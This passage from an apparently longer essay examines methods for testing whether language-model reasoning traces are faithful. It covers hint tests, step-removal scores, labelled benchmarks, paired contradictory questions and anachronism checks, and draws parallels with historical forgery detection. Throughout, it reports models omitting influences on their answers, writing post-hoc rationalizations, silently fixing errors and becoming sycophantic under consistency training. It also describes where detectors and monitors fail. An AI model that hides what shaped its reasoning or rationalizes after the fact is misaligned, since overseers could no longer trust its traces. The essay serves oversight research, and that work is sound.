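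These results show that the text, or the knowledge in it, influenced the answer, but not that the text was accurate. An invented figure, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's cosine of 0.8, can also influence an answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked how often a model would mention the hint if it had several attempts. They sampled 128 traces per question and kept the *n* whose answers had switched to the hinted one. If *c* of these mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one that does is

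faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor hint, the average for one model, Gemma-3-4B, reached nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness comes from limited space rather than from a failure to reflect the reasoning.

But faithful@k must rise with more attempts unless the model never mentions the hint or always does. Suppose 10 of 100 swayed traces mention it. The score is 0.10 for one attempt and 0.84 for 16, although the model's behaviour is the same and no individual trace had more room. Zaman and Srivastava answer the charge of cherry-picking by noting that the score hardly rose for their other two hints, which used metadata tags and black squares to mark an answer. They argue that random luck would have produced similar growth for every hint. That doesn't follow if the starting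 rates differ enough. A model that mentions a hint once in 1,000 traces would still score only about 0.016 after 16 attempts. Someone reading a single trace needs the score for one attempt.

Their best evidence comes from separating a hint's indirect effect on the answer, which passes through the trace, from its direct effect. They first measured the probability of the hinted answer given the original question and the trace the model had written for it. They then kept the question free of the hint but substituted the trace the model had written when given the hint. If this raises the probability from 10% to 50%, for example, the indirect effect is 40 percentage points. Adding the hint to the question while keeping the original trace gives the direct effect. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the traces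 influenced the answers even though they did not mention the professor. With the metadata hint, which gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger.

The language model that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint is a weak point of the experiment. Compared with manual annotations, its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

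One reply to them is that omission matters for oversight, whatever we call it. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. According to Young, it shows that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its traces omit key factors. The indirect effect strengthens this worry, because a hint can shape the argument without the reader seeing the hint.

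A hint test keeps only cases where the model gave a different answer without the hint. If the trace presents its stated reasons as enough to reach the new answer, it probably overstates them. Barez and colleagues therefore seem justified in calling such traces actively misleading in most of these cases. But Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention the hint doesn't prove that the stated steps played no part. A hint test measures whether a model discloses one influence that the researcher already knows about.

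### Perturbation tests

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of tests that alter a model's written reasoning. The researchers used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. In this case the answer clearly depended on the written steps.

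They also cut traces short after each sentence to see whether the model had already reached its final answer. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest of these sets, the model scored 96% with or without a trace, so the task did not require one.

Lanham and colleagues also ran two tests for hidden uses of the text. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not just benefiting from extra time to compute. Rewording the trace made little difference, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing. They intended each of their tests to rule out one kind of failure and did not treat a pass as proof of faithfulness.

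A later version of the test removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes. For a trace with T steps, the score is

score = (1/T) × Σ |P(answer | whole trace) − P(answer | trace without step i)|,

where the sum runs over all the steps. A high score is supposed to indicate a faithful trace. Take the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, and suppose that the model writes three steps: it needs the hypotenuse, the hypotenuse is 13 cm, and the sides add up to 30 cm. With the whole trace, it gives "30 cm" a probability of 0.90. Without the first step this falls to 0.85, without the second to 0.40, and without the third to 0.60. The changes are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.30, so the score is about 0.28.

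Suppose a stronger model writes the same trace and uses it in the same way, but could also solve the problem without it. When a step is missing, the model works out the perimeter again, so the probability never falls below 0.87 and the model's score is at most 0.03. The score has fallen because the model is more capable, although its trace is just as accurate.

Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests closed models by counting changes of answer. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that are each enough, with only the question, for the model to give the same answer. The combined score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). If a trace has six sentences, two of which are necessary and one of which is sufficient, the score is 0.33 ×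 0.83, or about 0.28.

Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six tasks. On school mathematics problems, removing a sentence from the reasoning trace changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 87.5% of the time, but changed GPT-5.4's only 8.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6's 4.8%. They call a trace "decorative" if it improves accuracy little and contains few necessary sentences. They attribute the high rates to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. That conclusion is partly circular, because Grok-4's developer has not disclosed how it was trained, and they used its behaviour to class its reasoning mode as lacking such training.

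Removing one sentence at a time from a trace can miss how much a model relies on the trace as a whole. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it wrote a trace, yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern "scaffolding" and infer that the particular steps are arbitrary. The steps could instead be redundant. If a trace states a result twice, removing one statement leaves the other for the model to use.

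Basu and Chakraborty answer the redundancy objection with a calculation. If a model had *k* independent routes to its answer, removing a sentence could disrupt at most 1/k of them. GPT-5.4's necessity in classifying reviews as positive or negative was 0.1%, which would imply 1,000 routes through a handful of sentences. They consider this absurd and conclude that the reasoning is decorative.

The calculation doesn't include a simpler way for the model to reach its answer. The test prompt repeats the review along with the remaining sentences, so the model can judge the review afresh. That alone is enough to make every sentence unnecessary. A low score therefore shows that the model could answer without a sentence, but not whether it used that sentence the first time.

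The scores also depend on the software that extracts the answer from the model's reply. In a task of sorting news stories by topic, the first version of this software looked for the category "world" before the others, so it often took a passing use of the word as the answer. With this error, Claude Opus appeared to have 27% accuracy and 73% necessity, which made the sentences in its reasoning look indispensable. After the correction, accuracy was 86% and necessity was 3.5%, which meant the sentences hardly affected the answer.

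### Edits that change the process

Even a carefully scored perturbation test assumes that the model treats an altered trace as it would treat its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found evidence against this assumption. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in small steps, using 256 traces with the same format. For 111 + 435, for instance, the trace first adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541. The researchers changed the 511 to 611 and checked whether the model would then write 641.

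The model followed edits to its reasoning steps 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it produced the original number instead of the edited one about half the time. The usual interpretation would be that the model had already computed the answer and did not use many of its written steps to reach it.

The researchers then let the model continue freely after an edit, and labelled 60 of the results by hand. In 44, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 2, it carried the error through to a wrong answer. In 8, it reasoned with the error but still gave the right answer, and in 6 it added a step to bring the sum back to the right answer. For example, after an edit to 252 + 175, it wrote 252 + 500 − 325. These added steps look like rationalization, but the model wrote them in response to the edit, so they don't show what it does in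 an undisturbed run.

To see what the edit had changed, Kang and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current computation. On the second addition step, the model normally followed an edit 21.1% of the time, but this rose to 73.3% when it was forced to use attention patterns recorded from unedited runs. With patterns from other edited runs, the rate was only 14.7%, so fixing the attention does not by itself explain the increase. The model seems to have detected the wrong number and relied on it less. In an unedited run, it probably relied on the written number much more than the simple test suggested.

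This evidence comes mainly from one small model and an easy task. Forcing a model's attention is also an intervention. Kang and colleagues changed digits rather than removing sentences, so their finding applies most directly to tests that add mistakes, though a missing sentence could trigger a similar response. Basu and Chakraborty prove that their score measures a causal effect, but the proof assumes that the model accepts the shortened trace as genuine, an assumption they call the proof's main limitation.

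### Checks against labelled traces

A direct way to evaluate these tests is to try them on traces already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 1,000 such traces from four models, covering logic, factual questions, mathematics and biology. Two annotators labelled each trace separately, discussed their disagreements, and discarded the cases they could not settle.

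The annotators could not observe the models' actual reasoning, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. The most common were skipped steps and selective explanations. Their final agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the domain, but this shows only that they came to apply the same criteria. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement applies here, because the labels record what two careful readers found suspicious, which may not be what the models did.

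Angdembay and colleagues used these labels to compare detection methods. They report each method's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random unfaithful trace higher than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

They found that a wrong answer alone predicted an "unfaithful" label fairly well. Wrong answers appeared in 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces and 281 of the 963 faithful ones. Treating every wrong answer as unfaithful would catch 69% of the unfaithful traces and clear 71% of the faithful ones. For a yes-or-no detector, the AUROC is the average of these two rates, or about 0.70. On the 633 traces with every measurement, the AUROC was 0.696. This method can't be used where the right answer is unknown, but a useful detector should beat its score.

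None of the specialised metrics beat the baseline of using wrong answers alone. Only GPT-4o-mini did, when prompted to read the question and the trace and rate how unfaithful the trace seemed. It scored 0.782 on the full set of 1,303 traces, compared with 0.703 for the baseline.

| Detector | All traces | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 0.696 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
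| Prompted judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

Step removal did worse than guessing because it tended to rate unfaithful traces as more faithful. Among traces with correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for faithful traces and 0.405 for unfaithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues' explanation is much the same as in the example of the stronger model and the triangle. A model that really solved a problem can often solve it again when a step is missing, but a model that wrote its steps to fit an answer it could not derive cannot do this, so its answer changes. Step removal measures how much the answer depends on the written steps, and on these questions that dependence was often stronger in the rationalizations.

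They found the same reversal in their own set of hinted traces, where the labels came from the experiment rather than from annotators. Step removal scored 0.389 for one model and 0.251 for the other. They caution that this is not fully independent support, because the faithful traces in that set came from problems the model could solve unaided, so its answers were likely to survive the loss of a step. Angdembay and colleagues report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) also found AUROCs below chance when they tested related metrics against labels they had constructed rather than collected from annotators.

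No metric did detectably better than chance on traces with wrong answers, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest ability. This gap is serious because an honest mistake and a fabricated justification call for different responses. The prompted judge did better than chance on these traces, but much worse than it did on traces with correct answers.

The judge's lead may come partly from sharing the annotators' impressions, since both read the text for signs of unfaithfulness. The annotators probably also knew which answers were wrong, as Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge, and that could have inflated the link between error and unfaithfulness. The size of that link is also uncertain. Shen and colleagues report 204 unfaithful traces with wrong answers and 185 with correct ones, a much more even split than the 233 and 107 in the data that Angdembay and colleagues analysed.

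Researchers can produce unfaithful traces on purpose instead of relying on annotators to find them, but the results depend on how they produce the traces. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to justify a given answer, and compared the results with traces in which the same models had solved the problem. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, could tell the two apart in every model. But in the two models where the researchers could check, these probes did not detect the traces that annotators had labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on traces that followed a hint without mentioning it did somewhat better, with an average AUROC of 0.616 on traces with wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B. Rationalizations that models write on instruction may therefore be a poor guide to those they produce without being told to.

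## Internal consistency

A reader can check a single reasoning trace for contradictions between its steps, or compare what the same model wrote about related questions. Historians likewise check a letter for contradictions and compare it with the author's other letters. With reasoning traces, comparing several has worked much better than inspecting one.

### The charters of Saint-Denis

Lazăr (2020) explains in *Critical History, Subversion and Self-Subversion* that one of the main rules behind Papenbroeck's attack on the early Frankish charters was that the older a charter was supposed to be, the less a scholar should believe it. The Benedictines' charters were very old, so he concluded that they were not authentic, which threatened the order's reputation and its title to property.

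According to Catholic Answers' *Jean Mabillon*, Mabillon received the task of defending the charters and used it to set out general principles of documentary criticism. His criteria included a text's internal coherence and the document's physical features, and he expected historians to apply them all together. Lazăr reports that Mabillon blamed Papenbroeck's scepticism on a poor knowledge of methods and on too few documents. Papenbroeck admitted complete defeat in a public letter. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Papal Diplomatics*, he also adopted Mabillon's system, although other scholars, such as Germon and Hardouin in France, kept rejecting it.

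Duranti says that Papenbroeck wrongly condemned the charter of Dagobert, but History of Information's *Mabillon Founds the Formal Study of Palaeography and Diplomatics* credits him with proving it a forgery. Even if he was right about this charter, his rule was wrong because it also condemned genuine ones.

Papenbroeck's rule concerned age, but a reader who expects sound reasoning to be tidy can make the same mistake about contradictions.

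### Contradictions within one trace

Software can check a trace for contradictions with a classifier that labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or neither. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) split each trace into sentences and ran the classifier on every neighbouring pair. A trace of 11 sentences has 10 such pairs, so one contradiction would give a contradiction rate of 10%. This method misses contradictions between sentences that aren't neighbours, such as the second and the ninth, and it doesn't flag a sentence that is unrelated to the one before. A stricter check requires each step to follow from the earlier ones, but such checks scored close to chance on the labelled traces of FaithCoT-Bench.

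Şenol and colleagues tested seven models on four benchmarks. Across the 28 combinations, the coherence score did not correlate significantly with accuracy or with any of their four other measures, such as whether a model gives the same answer when asked again. They take this as a sign that the score captures something the other measures miss. But a score that was mostly noise would show the same pattern, and they cite earlier work in which scores from such classifiers had a correlation of at most 0.453 with human judgements.

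One reason to expect little from internal consistency checks is that developers train models to write coherent text, whether or not it is faithful. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku trace, the model worked backward from the final answer to an invented cosine value, so the two agree perfectly.

The other reason is that models make mistakes in otherwise honest reasoning and sometimes correct them without saying so. Suppose a model writes that 17 + 25 = 43 and then uses 42 in the next line. The trace contradicts itself, but nothing suggests that the model had settled on its final answer in advance.

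Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied how GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which are now old models, recover from errors in their reasoning. They collected the models' reasoning traces from correctly solved school mathematics problems, changed one number in each trace, and let the model continue from there. When they checked the results manually, they found that the model sometimes pointed out the error and corrected it, and sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning any error, which they call an unfaithful recovery.

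All three models recovered more often when the number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more announced corrections and fewer silent ones, while the other two mainly made more silent ones. Asking the models to watch for mistakes increased announced corrections in all three and generally reduced silent ones. The number of contradictions in a trace can therefore change with the wording of the prompt, so a threshold that works for one model and task may wrongly flag sound traces from another.

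The researchers planted these errors, and the study by Kang and colleagues suggests that a model may treat an edited number differently from one it wrote itself. The experiment therefore shows that models can correct errors silently, but not how often they do so when nobody has edited their reasoning. A silent correction is a small failure of faithfulness, because the model must have got the right number from somewhere other than the written step, but it is weak evidence that the whole argument is a rationalization.

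A more demanding check is whether the written argument supports the conclusion. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, using six models and 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. They left out problems with easily guessed answers and kept only the responses with correct answers. A language model picked out the steps that the argument depended on and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each, to find illogical leaps that were not acknowledged in the trace. The researchers then reviewed the flagged responses themselves.

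In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running without its extended thinking mode, had to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. It found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried one set of numbers, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" had shown there were no solutions for any n of 2 or more. Its answer, n = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination.

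The same trace also contains a harmless slip. The model gives its solution for n = 1 as a = 3, b = 3, c = 2, but its arithmetic uses b = 2 and c = 3. A search for contradictions could flag this slip and miss the unsupported claim about every larger n.

If an answer is correct and hard to guess, but the written argument does not support it, the model probably had some other basis for it. Memory of the published solution doesn't fully explain the shortcuts, because they also appeared on problems from the 2024 competition, held after the models' training data ended. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated new responses to problems with confirmed shortcuts, 65% contained one, compared with 18.8% overall. The strongest models also identified the shortcuts as illogical when asked to grade their own work. They may not have detected them while writing, since people also find mistakes on rereading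 that they missed the first time.

### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

A reader who follows an argument can usually say which steps the conclusion depends on. It would be natural to assume that these steps also did the most to lead the model to its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this assumption by measuring each step's effect. They restarted the model 50 times from the text just before a step and 50 times from the text just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

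effect of a step = P(same answer | text including the step) − P(same answer | text before the step).

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that it might have given point A the wrong coordinates. The second remark raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to find a wrong sign. The first had no effect on that chance, though it looks equally important.

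Du and colleagues call a reasoning step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps met this standard in traces from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to find the consequential steps by reading the traces. The best of these judges beat chance, but scored only about a ninth of what the noise in the measurements would have allowed. Training the judges on measured effects helped, mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in traces with wrong answers, but only 8% to 16% were in traces with correct answers. For comparison, Du and colleagues also picked the top steps using effects estimated from half of the reruns. When they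 checked these picks against the other half, about 61% and 72% were consequential.

The success on wrong answers may be partly superficial, because the consequential step in those traces was often the one where the model stated its final answer, which is easy to find. The readers in this experiment were language models, so people might do better or worse.

A step with no measured effect may still be logically necessary. If a model is certain to work out 12 × 12 correctly, the line stating 144 won't change its chance of success, even though the rest of the calculation needs it. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the other 98% of steps are unnecessary, but it does show that even a reader who can explain the role of each line in a coherent trace has little idea which lines changed the model's chance of success.

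### Paired questions

Comparing traces avoids some of these problems, because a model that answers two questions in separate conversations cannot adjust one answer to fit the other. Arcuschin and colleagues used pairs of ordinary factual questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", without planting hints or editing the model's text. Answering Yes to both is contradictory, and so is answering No to both unless X and Y are the same size.

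The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model each version of the question in a fresh conversation.
2. Repeat this several times, to separate a steady tendency from chance.
3. Look for pairs where the model keeps giving the same answer to both versions.
4. Compare the reasons in the two sets of traces.

Asking each question repeatedly matters because a model that knew nothing about X and Y, and answered at random, would give the same answer to both versions half the time. A single Yes to both is weak evidence of anything but ignorance. Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on about 4,800 pairs of questions covering 29 properties, generating ten responses to each question.

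GPT-4o-mini gave systematically contradictory answers on 13% of the pairs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%. Models trained to reason at length did so far less often, with rates of 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to models from late 2026.

The lowest rates are also hard to interpret, since 0.04% of 4,800 pairs is only about two pairs. The researchers estimate that about 2% of their data is still ambiguous, and ambiguous questions can produce apparent contradictions. Stricter filtering had already lowered the rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%.

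The traces in a contradictory pair were often plausible when read separately. Suppose a model is asked whether Lake A is bigger than Lake B. It gives their areas as 500 and 450 square kilometres and answers Yes. Asked whether Lake B is bigger than Lake A, it gives Lake B an area of 520 and answers Yes again. Arcuschin and colleagues call this biased fact inconsistency. They use the term argument switching for cases where the model keeps the same facts but changes the argument, for instance by comparing areas in one trace and depths in the other.

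Their explanation is that the models are biased towards Yes or No on certain kinds of question and then write reasons to match. They call this implicit post-hoc rationalization, and describe their evidence for the cause as preliminary. A more benign explanation is that the models recall the facts unreliably and produce different figures on different occasions. Each trace could then be a faithful report of a process that went wrong.

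Poor recall cannot explain the pairs in which the model used the same facts both times. Among the eight models with at least 30 contradictory pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs involved argument switching alone, and a median of 52% involved changed facts alone. When the facts changed, random errors of memory should help the favoured answer about as often as they hurt it. If the errors consistently help it, the wording of the question has probably influenced which figures the model produced, and a trace that presents those figures as simply remembered omits that influence.

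This method detects a preference only if it depends on the question's wording. If a model always chose the more famous lake and made up areas to justify the choice, it would answer both versions consistently, even though every trace would be a rationalization. Contradictory answers are also part of the evidence on the disputed trace of Claude Mythos 5.

### Changing the stated reason

A researcher can test a model's stated reason by changing the fact it cites and checking whether the answer changes. If a model writes that it rejected a loan application because the applicant's income was too low, the researcher can raise the income and change nothing else. If the model still rejects the application in nearly every rerun, low income was probably not decisive. Unlike a hint test, this test starts from an influence the model mentioned.

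*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates experiments of this type. CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of many thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A second model looks for surprising behaviour, proposes causes, and tests them by editing the prompt and running the first model again. A typical investigation involves 5 to 15 experiments and costs one or two dollars.

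Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down, and adds min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters a and b, which doesn't change what the function does, reduced the error to 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. If Gemma's responses had included a claim that it got the range by tracing the arithmetic, this experiment would have been strong evidence against that claim.

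Karvonen and colleagues ran most of their experiments with written reasoning turned off, so the main results concern behaviour rather than reasoning traces. When they applied the system to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible trace, including some cases of unfaithful reasoning. This evidence is newer than the paired questions and comes from prompts not designed to mislead the model.

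They had to exclude some results because an edit changed several things at once or because the behaviour was unstable. The hero of a story might change from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording, for no reason anyone could identify. An unstable answer will often change when a researcher alters the stated reason, so the trace will appear to pass. Researchers can guard against this by also making an irrelevant edit of similar size and comparing the effects.

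An unchanged answer can also have more than one explanation. The model may have relied on the applicant's low income the first time, then rejected the applicant for another reason once the income was higher. The result therefore contradicts the trace only if the trace called income the deciding factor, rather than one reason among several.

Asking a model what would change its answer is quicker than running the experiment, but the reply also needs checking. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. Both improved, and they did about as well as a stronger model that had only read the same conversation. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B also learned to predict each other's behaviour from the same data, each as well as the other predicted its own. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, such predictions are no evidence of self-knowledge, because an outsider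 could match them.

### Consistent answers and the process behind them

Tests that use paired questions or edited prompts don't examine a model's internal workings. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that such tests therefore measure self-consistency, meaning whether the model's outputs agree with one another, and not faithfulness. A model could produce an answer and a matching explanation through unrelated internal processes. It could also use the same parameters to produce two contradictory answers. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

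To support this, they ran several existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks. The results differed widely from test to test, which would be odd if the tests all measured one property.

Parcalabescu and Frank also propose CC-SHAP, a measure that does not rely on planted words. It estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer by hiding different combinations of words and recording how the model's probabilities change. It then does the same for the explanation and compares the two patterns. If the word "income" strongly influenced the rejection but barely influenced the explanation, the score would be low. Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as a small step closer to the model's workings but still classify it as a measure of self-consistency.

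Their objection is sound when a trace passes the consistency test, because a model with a stable bias would give consistent answers just as a faithful model would. It has less force when a trace fails, because if two accounts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a reader can tell that without looking inside the model.

A contradiction between two traces refutes different things depending on what the traces claim. If a model gives Lake B an area of 450 square kilometres in one trace and 520 in the other, at least one figure is wrong, but both traces could still be accurate reports of what the model recalled on each occasion. So for a model that chooses its words partly at random, it is slightly too strong to call consistency "necessary" for faithfulness. But if one trace gives area as the model's measure of a lake's size and the other gives depth, at least one of them is false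 as a description of how the model generally decides. Likewise, if a trace describes income as the deciding factor and the model's answer doesn't depend on income, the claim is false whatever parameters produced it.

These tests could lose some of their value if developers start training models to pass them. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for such training and proposes scoring a model on groups of related answers instead of one answer at a time. In the simplest version, a consistent pair scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores −1. Training then raises the average score while preserving the model's other abilities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest using their reversed questions in the same way.

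Such training could make traces more faithful if it rewarded a model for describing its own behaviour correctly, which Pres and colleagues also recommend. Rewarding only matching answers is riskier, because a model could learn to favour the famous lake every time. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which consistency training made a model agree with its users more often. Before treating consistent answers as evidence, a reader would need to know whether the developer had trained the model on similar questions.

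## Anachronism: signs that the answer came before the reasoning

A model's traces can be fully consistent with one another and still give a false impression of when the model settled on its answer. Historians check a record's date by looking for anachronisms, such as a mention of something that did not exist at that date.

### Valla and Porphyry

Lorenzo Valla's refutation of the Donation of Constantine is the classic example. He circulated it in manuscript in 1440, but it was not printed until 1517, according to History of Information's *Lorenzo Valla Proves that the Donation of Constantine is a Forgery*. Valla compared the wording of the supposed fourth-century grant with the Latin and the institutions of Constantine's time. The grant says the emperor made his decision together with "all our satraps", and Valla objected that he had never read of a Roman satrap, even in the provinces. It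 also gives the pope supremacy over four other church seats, including Constantinople. The town on that site was then still called Byzantium, and later in the same document Constantine says he plans to build a city there and name it after himself. Valla also quotes the proverb "Liars need good memories" (Christopher Coleman's translation, Project Gutenberg).

In the Donation, the emperor also says that he has placed the finished document on the body of St Peter. Valla compared this to the Book of Job. When he was young, someone told him that Job had written it, and he asked how Job could have mentioned his own death.

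In *The Donation of Constantine*, Pearse (2001) checks which of Valla's arguments still hold. He notes that Romans began to use "satrap" for high officials only in the middle of the eighth century, which is also when the forger probably worked. An anachronism can therefore disprove a stated date and also suggest the real one. Pearse allows that a copyist might have introduced the word by mistake. He gives more weight to errors that miscopying could not explain, such as granting the Roman clergy as a class the rank of consul when there were only two consuls at a time.

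A different kind of false date appears in prophecies written after the event. In the Book of Daniel, a Jewish exile in Babylon in the sixth century BC has visions of later kings and wars. Porphyry, a third-century AD philosopher, argued that the real author lived in Judaea under Antiochus Epiphanes, some four centuries after the exile. His evidence was that the book was accurate up to the time of Antiochus and wrong about later events, which its author could not have foreseen.

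Porphyry's argument survives largely in Jerome's *Commentary on Daniel* (English translation 1958), where Jerome set out to refute it. Jerome replied that the attack was evidence of Daniel's accuracy, since the predictions were so exact that unbelievers mistook them for history. But accuracy about events before Antiochus can't settle the dispute, because a true prophet and a later historian would both get them right. The two explanations differ only over what comes next, and Jerome held that this part of the text described the Antichrist at the end of the world, so its predictions had not yet failed. According to the University of Fribourg, most modern critics agree with Porphyry about the date.

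Porphyry also pointed out that two puns in the story of Susanna work in Greek but not in Hebrew, and concluded that the whole book of Daniel was a Greek invention. Jerome answered that the Hebrew text does not include this story, so the puns were not evidence about the rest of the book. Anachronisms have the same limit, since one suspicious passage may be a later addition to a genuine text.

The Book of Daniel is a closer parallel to a reasoning trace than the Donation of Constantine is, because a language model doesn't have to imitate the language of another period. The writer Porphyry described could avoid every anachronistic word. He only had to present events he already knew about as predictions, and a model does much the same when it writes steps towards an answer that was already fixed.

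### Steps that use the answer too early

The steps of a trace are undated, but their order implies a sequence. A reader assumes that each step depends only on the question, general knowledge and the steps above it. An anachronism is a step that relies on something the model has not yet derived in the trace, most importantly the answer. If the first step depends on the answer, the model already had the answer by then, even if it presents the answer as a discovery several lines later.

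Suppose a taxi charges €7 plus €3 per kilometre, a ride cost €52, and a model has to work out the distance. It might write:

1. The distance part of the fare is 3 × 15 = €45.
2. Adding the fixed charge gives 45 + 7 = €52, which matches the fare.
3. The ride was therefore 15 km.

The 15 in the first step is an anachronism, because it is not in the question and the model has not derived it. The model might instead write:

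1. Taking off the fixed charge leaves 52 − 7 = €45.
2. At €3 per kilometre, €45 pays for 45 ÷ 3 = 15 km.
3. The ride was therefore 15 km.

This version contains no anachronism, since every number comes from the question or an earlier step. But if the user had added "I think it was 15 km", the model could have taken the answer from the user and written the same lines, so checking the text for anachronisms catches only careless rationalizations.

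Even the visible anachronism is weaker evidence than it looks. The problem is easy enough that the model could have solved it in its activations before writing anything, then written a check of the answer instead of the steps that produced it. The first step would have been acceptable if it had begun "Try 15 km".

A wrong suggestion leaves more evidence for a reader to find. If the user had suggested 16 km, the model could have reached that answer only through a false step, such as subtracting a fixed charge of €4 to leave €48. That false step is like the point where Daniel's predictions fail. Working backwards from an answer ensures that the steps reach it, but not that they are correct. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer to a false cosine, its trace did not use that answer too early, but a reader could have found the error with a calculator.

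### Traces written from a known answer

To find out how often such clues appear, researchers need traces that they know a model wrote after seeing the answer. Developers already produce these as training data. They often have good answers to questions but no written reasoning, so they show a model the question and the answer and ask it to write the steps between them, which then read like a derivation.

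In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model write traces of this kind for questions that people had put to chatbots. They measured the answer's influence in three ways. One was word overlap, which is roughly the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the trace. Another was how much the trace helped a model predict the answer. The third, which they call trajectory anchoring, was how much the answer helped the model predict the trace:

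trajectory anchoring = average over tokens of [H(next token | question, trace so far) − H(next token | question, answer, trace so far)],

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction. If the average uncertainty is 2.0 bits without the answer and 1.5 bits with it, trajectory anchoring is 0.5 bits. A high value means that the answer was steering the text as the model wrote it, even if none of the answer's words appear.

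Peng and colleagues also told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. On a scale they set using reference texts, word overlap fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5. They compare this to a person who is told not to think of a white bear and thinks of it more. The entropy figures show that a trace can look less dependent on the answer while becoming more dependent on it, but they don't show that the model was monitoring itself in the way a person might.

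They then compared the traces with control texts, including reasoning that the model wrote without seeing the answer. Under the ordinary prompt, 38.0% of the traces written from a known answer scored low on both of the deeper measures, which put them in the same region as the blind reasoning. As a test for backdating, the two measures would miss more than a third of known cases, even though they use the model's probabilities, which most readers don't have. To judge the test fully, we would also need to know how often blind reasoning falls outside that region.

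The share rose to 54.8% when the model first drafted an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then filled it in. Peng and colleagues count these traces as authentic reasoning. But the model could see the answer at both stages, so the outline made it harder to detect that the answer came before the reasoning.

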